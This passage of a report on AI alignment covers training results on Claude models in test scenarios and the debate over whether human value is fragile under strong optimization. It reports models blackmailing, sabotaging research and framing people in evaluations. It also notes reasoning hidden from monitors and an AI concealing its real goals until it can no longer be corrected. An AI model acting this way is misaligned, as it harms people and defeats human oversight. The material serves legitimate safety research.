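A chatbot's values are not stored in a separate function that designers can inspect. Developers judge them by testing how the model behaves, so the test score acts as the proxy. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe what happened when the company Anthropic tried to improve such a score. Their tests put a Claude model in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Further training on different datasets gave these results:

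| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Situations like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

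Training on situations like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Training on the advice data gave the best results on an older version of those audits, even though that data was much less like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma instead of the model. Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on situations like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on situations like the tests.

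The audit result is stronger evidence than the test scores, which were partly a product of selection. Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their datasets on the same tests, so the best score probably overstates performance somewhat, as the optimizer's curse predicts. The failure on the audits was mainly due to their distance from the training data, which covered a narrow set of situations. Training on cases similar to the tests also made the tests a poorer guide to behaviour elsewhere, and Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky for that reason.

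In the last step of producing the advice data, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%, so the data's difference from the tests does not fully explain why they worked. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can work better than only showing it examples.

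They also suggest that the original failures occurred because, where safety training provides too little coverage, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly. This loosely resembles the drift toward a constant, though here the model falls back on a complex pattern of behaviour. Consistent with this explanation, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment.

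Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Model Spec Midtraining* that earlier training affects what a model learns from later examples. They trained models first on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples learned different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. As with the 100 protein networks, the examples alone did not determine what the models did on other inputs.

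Other broad training has carried over to new situations, though not reliably. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that reward traits such as truthfulness improved results on several other alignment benchmarks. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, using their own data. The improvement extended to subject areas outside the training set and to prompts that pressed the model to adopt a bad persona. The results were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data were not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

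Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic about Anthropic's overall record, reporting that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This may make the remaining failures harder to find, since a model's outputs may show less of what led to them. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

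## The dispute over whether human value is fragile

The dispute over whether human value is fragile concerns an optimizer powerful enough to shape the whole future. Its mistakes might be permanent, whereas people can throw away a bad summary or a protein that doesn't bind.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. Readers often draw a broader lesson, that strongly optimizing even a slightly wrong value function leads to a nearly worthless future. The argument for this has three premises:

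1. Any proxy U that people write or train will differ from V.
2. A strong optimizer will reach options unlike those on which people checked U.
3. At the option it picks, the difference will be large enough to cost nearly all the value.

Cross and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with this use of "fragile". They prove that such proxies can exist, but not that anyone is likely to build one.

### Boredom and consciousness

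Yudkowsky's examples each remove one value from an otherwise complete set. A mind that lacked boredom might replay a single highly optimized experience forever. A mind that valued feelings but not what they are about might feel that it had helped a friend or made a discovery when it had done neither. A mind that valued everything except subjective experience might make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this is possible.

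Only some omissions would be this bad. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and suggests that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value.

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence need not see endless repetition as pointless. In his account, an agent explores only because it doesn't yet know which option is best. Once the likely gain from further search no longer justifies the time and resources it takes, the agent does best by repeating the best option it has found. People also want novelty for its own sake, but Yudkowsky regards this as an accident of evolution that most possible optimizers would not share.

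Yudkowsky writes, "A single blow and all value shatters." This can be true if V is a product, but not if V is a sum of ten roughly equal terms, since losing one would remove only a tenth of the value. Consciousness plausibly acts as a factor, since friendship and discovery seem worth little if nobody experiences them. A sense of humour seems more like one term in a sum.

The loss also depends on how far the missing value can fall. In *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess that efficient thinking doesn't require consciousness, so an optimizer that didn't value consciousness might produce very little of it. They put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at well under 50%, but stress that they are very uncertain.

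### Leaving boredom out and getting it wrong

The kind of error in a proxy matters a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. A mind has 1,000 periods to fill with one experience each. One experience has quality 10 and 999 others have quality 9. People value an experience fully the first time and each repetition half as much as the time before, so repeating the best one for all 1,000 periods is worth only about 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20. The best plan uses every experience once and is worth 10 + 999 × 9 = 9,001.

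Now take proxies that are right about everything except how much value an experience keeps each time it is repeated:

| Value kept at each repetition, according to U | Times the optimizer uses the best experience | V of the chosen plan | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 1 | 9,001 | 0% |
| 95% | 3 | 8,990.5 | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 106 | 8,066 | 10% |
| 100% (no boredom) | 1,000 | 20 | 99.8% |

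All four proxies match V exactly on plans without repetition, so no one can tell them apart by judging those plans. Leaving boredom out is as disastrous as Yudkowsky claims, but a proxy that includes far too little boredom, at 95%, does almost no harm.

The loss can be small even when the uniform error is large. The 95% proxy has a large uniform error because it overrates by about 5,400 a plan that uses each of 100 experiences ten times. The optimizer doesn't pick that plan, because more varied plans still score higher under U. At the plan it does pick, D is only about 11.

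### Grace's objection and the maximized face

The researcher Katja Grace objects that the usual examples of fragility leave a value out entirely. Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), quotes Grace's comparison with faces. One could call human faces fragile because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but networks that learn from pictures of faces make only small errors and almost never omit the nose. Grace expects a value function learned from many examples to have similarly small errors. Grace suggests that even a written description of human values might come close if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years.

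Critics reply that generating a typical face differs from maximizing a face score. A generator learns the distribution of real faces, and even its most probable output is an ordinary face. A classifier scores how face-like any image is, and searching for the highest-scoring image tends to turn up noise and strange patterns. A value proxy resembles the classifier, because an optimizer searches for whatever the proxy scores highest. The realistic faces are therefore evidence that the error is small under the base distribution, but the dispute is about D(c), the error at the optimizer's point.

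Defenders of the comparison answer that an AI could plan the way image generators draw, by sampling from a model of plausible plans and using a score to steer towards good ones. That would avoid many bizarre plans, but only by keeping the optimizer close to the model's training data. One critic predicts that if a generator had learned from every kind of image except faces, steering it with a face score would produce nightmarish images. The critic also expects most very good futures to look strange to us today, and so thinks that staying close to the data would rule them out.

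It is also unclear which test is relevant. Carlsmith points out in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that an image model asked for the most cat-like image possible produces quite reasonable cats. Searching directly for the input that a network scores as most cat-like is a different test. If a powerful planner works more like the image model than like the direct search, Grace's comparison is better evidence than the critics allow.

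Another reply is that an AI might learn human values accurately and still not pursue them. The first premise then concerns the function the AI optimizes, which may be much further from V than the AI's best model of V is. Yudkowsky now seems to expect this sort of failure. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he explains that the 2025 book doesn't rely much on the old fragility thesis because current methods are unlikely to produce such a near miss. He expects a function that is partly right on the training distribution but has its maximum somewhere designers never intended. Showing that near misses are harmless would not answer this version of the argument.

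### Which errors, and what acts on them

A review of Grace's post argues that both sides are debating an incomplete claim. Fragility is how much the value of the outcome changes when the goals steering it change slightly. Measuring it requires specifying which changes in goals to consider and what process turns goals into outcomes. For example, the same flawed U can be disastrous in a maximizer but tolerable in a quantilizer.

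The choice of errors can reverse the verdict even when V and the optimizer stay the same. Near its best point, let V fall by hx²/2 at distance x, where h measures how sharply it curves. One kind of error puts the optimum 0.1 away from where it should be. Another gives U a slope that is wrong by 0.1, which moves the optimum by 0.1/h. The value losses are:

| Curvature h | Optimum misplaced by 0.1 | Slope wrong by 0.1 |
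|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |

Sharply curved values are a hundred times more fragile than flat ones under the first kind of error and a hundred times less fragile under the second.

A commenter on Grace's post suggested asking under which measure of distance value is fragile, a question the Lipschitz bounds also raise. In a later exchange with the reviewer, the commenter suggested treating the process as a constraint on which states of the world the optimizer can reach. In this report's terms, the process would determine the feasible set.

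Some readers made a similar complaint in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay in 2009. One objected that the claim was "not even properly defined" without some way of enumerating possible value functions and sampling from them. Yudkowsky compared hoping for a good outcome without human values to hoping that a random lottery ticket will win: "big space, small target, poor aim".

People's chance of hitting a target depends on their aim as well as the target's size. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. The number of bad value functions is therefore weak evidence about what training will produce. As with simplicity priors, the outcome depends on which functions the training process favours.

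The review also points out a gap in the original claim, since a future that nobody optimizes for human values need not be nearly worthless. It fills the gap by arguing that a decent world uses resources that could be used differently to advance most other goals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's swap argument makes this step precise, and it too depends on how low the neglected attributes can go.

### Fragility between humans

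In informal notes, Carlsmith defines value fragility without mentioning AI, as the claim that if two agents' values differ slightly after reflection, a future optimized intensely for one agent's values will be quite poor by the other's.

The claim that human value is fragile is separate from the claim that reflection leads people with slightly different psychologies to different values. People might all reach the same values on reflection, in which case fragility would not make one person's optimized future bad by another's values. Or they might reach different values but still want similar futures. Both claims must hold for people to have reason to expect little from a future that someone else has optimized. Carlsmith doubts the claim about reflection, at least for small variations on one person, and would not be surprised if the futures many other people would choose after reflection were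 very good.

Extremal Goodhart is the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith has found. If the correlation between U and V disappears in the larger space that a strong optimizer searches, the option with the highest U has the same expected V as a random option. Carlsmith adds that someone still has to explain when and why the correlation disappears. The results on heavy and light tails partly explain this for errors that are independent of V.

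Even a random outcome isn't equally bad by everyone's values. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might be fairly content with a universe of paperclips. Fragility can also be asymmetric. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist loses nothing if a paperclip maximizer takes over, but the maximizer loses nearly everything if that agent takes over instead.

The extremal argument applies to humans as well as machines. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest surplus of happiness over suffering, agree with negative utilitarians, who want only to minimize suffering, about most everyday decisions. With unlimited power, the first group might fill the universe with bliss and the second might leave it empty. Even two classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure could each produce a future that the other thought nearly worthless. Some of Carlsmith's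 friends hold views that accept experience machines or endless repetition of the best experience, although Yudkowsky considers what these leave out a catastrophic loss.

Taken to its conclusion, the extremal argument implies that people should trust only their present selves with the future. Carlsmith rejects that conclusion and thinks many humans would create a future far better than one filled with paperclips. If so, either strong optimization doesn't magnify the kind of small differences found between human values, or the extremal argument overstates the danger in general. The human case can't show which explanation applies to AI, because AIs may differ from people much more than people differ from one another.

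Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, makes a related objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Hanson argues that their reasoning proves too much because it would apply to any descendants changed by selection or training. Hanson also doubts that joy is rare among possible minds and that we can learn nothing from a mind's training about what it will later want. Some defenders reply that AI values may change faster and are easier to reshape than human ones, but Hanson answers that culture already changes human values quickly. The disagreement is partly about how large the changes will be, which the word "slightly" does not specify.

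People live with their differences partly because nobody has the power to optimize everything. Carlsmith therefore thinks the problem is partly how to balance power, but warns that a balance among many AIs would be little comfort if none of them valued anything people care about.

A little concern for others can also make a large difference. Suppose an agent divides one unit of resources between its own projects, a, and someone else's, b. If it maximizes a + 0.01 log b, it gives the other person 1%. That may be plenty for someone with modest needs, but someone who values resources in proportion to their quantity loses 99% of the value they would get from the whole unit. If the agent instead maximizes a + 0.01b, it gives nothing. The weight on the other person's projects matters less here than the shape of the function it multiplies.

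### Rules about actions

In the later essay, Carlsmith grants that value is fragile when an AI optimizes very hard for long-term outcomes. But designers could instead build AIs that follow instructions and refuse certain kinds of action, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. Such a rule only has to classify the options the AI actually faces. An image classifier can label cats reliably even though it would poorly judge which possible image is the most cat-like. Likewise, two AIs with slightly different concepts of honesty might agree about every plan they ever consider.

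This replaces a bound on error at a maximum with a low misclassification rate, which is much easier to check. But a strong search for some other goal can still find the rule's mistakes. Suppose one in 10,000 plans an AI considers is harmful but allowed by the rule, and such plans score best on the AI's goal. If the plans are independent, the AI has a 1% chance of choosing a harmful one after considering 100 plans and a 63% chance after 10,000.

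AI safety researchers call this problem the nearest unblocked strategy. Carlsmith acknowledges it and wants developers to restrict the AI's options as well as its motives. The proposal is most convincing for AIs of intermediate ability, which would have fewer ways around a rule than more capable AIs and whose work people could still evaluate.

### What each position assumes

The positions rest on different mathematical assumptions:

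| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Losing one value destroys nearly everything | V is far from additive, and the missing value can fall very low |
| The highest-scoring option is no better than a random one | U and V are unrelated among the options with the highest U |
| Learned proxies fail only in minor ways | D is small at the optimizer's point, which a bound on uniform error would guarantee |
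| Nearly right concepts of value lead to nearly as good futures | V is smooth under the distance that makes the concepts "nearly right", and the optimizer stays near the data |
| Sampling plausible plans or forbidding certain actions is enough | The optimizer is limited |

Part of the dispute is about what "small error" means. The error Yudkowsky describes is small because it affects one item among many, while the error Grace describes is small because the learned function does well on typical cases. Neither meaning implies a small uniform error or a large D(c). A critic who shows that a proxy omits boredom and a defender who shows that it rarely errs in ordinary life may both be describing the same case, in the last row of the boredom table.

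They also use different standards for a bad outcome. Grace suggests that a somewhat misaligned future might still be a wondrous utopia, only not the best one. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* counts a future as mostly great only if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible future. A future could lose more than half of that value and still be far better than the present.

Other disagreements are about facts, including what the maximum of a learned value function looks like and whether people will be able to keep correcting it. Grace argues that if AI doesn't take over abruptly, the outcome depends on whether people can correct its values faster than its influence grows. Companies and political systems already pursue goals that differ from most people's values, and laws and social pressure continually push them back toward those values. The three premises don't include the assumption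 that errors become permanent, but if errors can be corrected, they need not ruin the whole future.

How much time people would have to correct a problem depends on the shape of the error. A gradual decline, like the one Gao and colleagues measured, would give people a chance to notice, but a thin spike would give little warning. An AI that hid its real goals could also look well aligned until people could no longer correct it, so slow growth in its influence would help much less.
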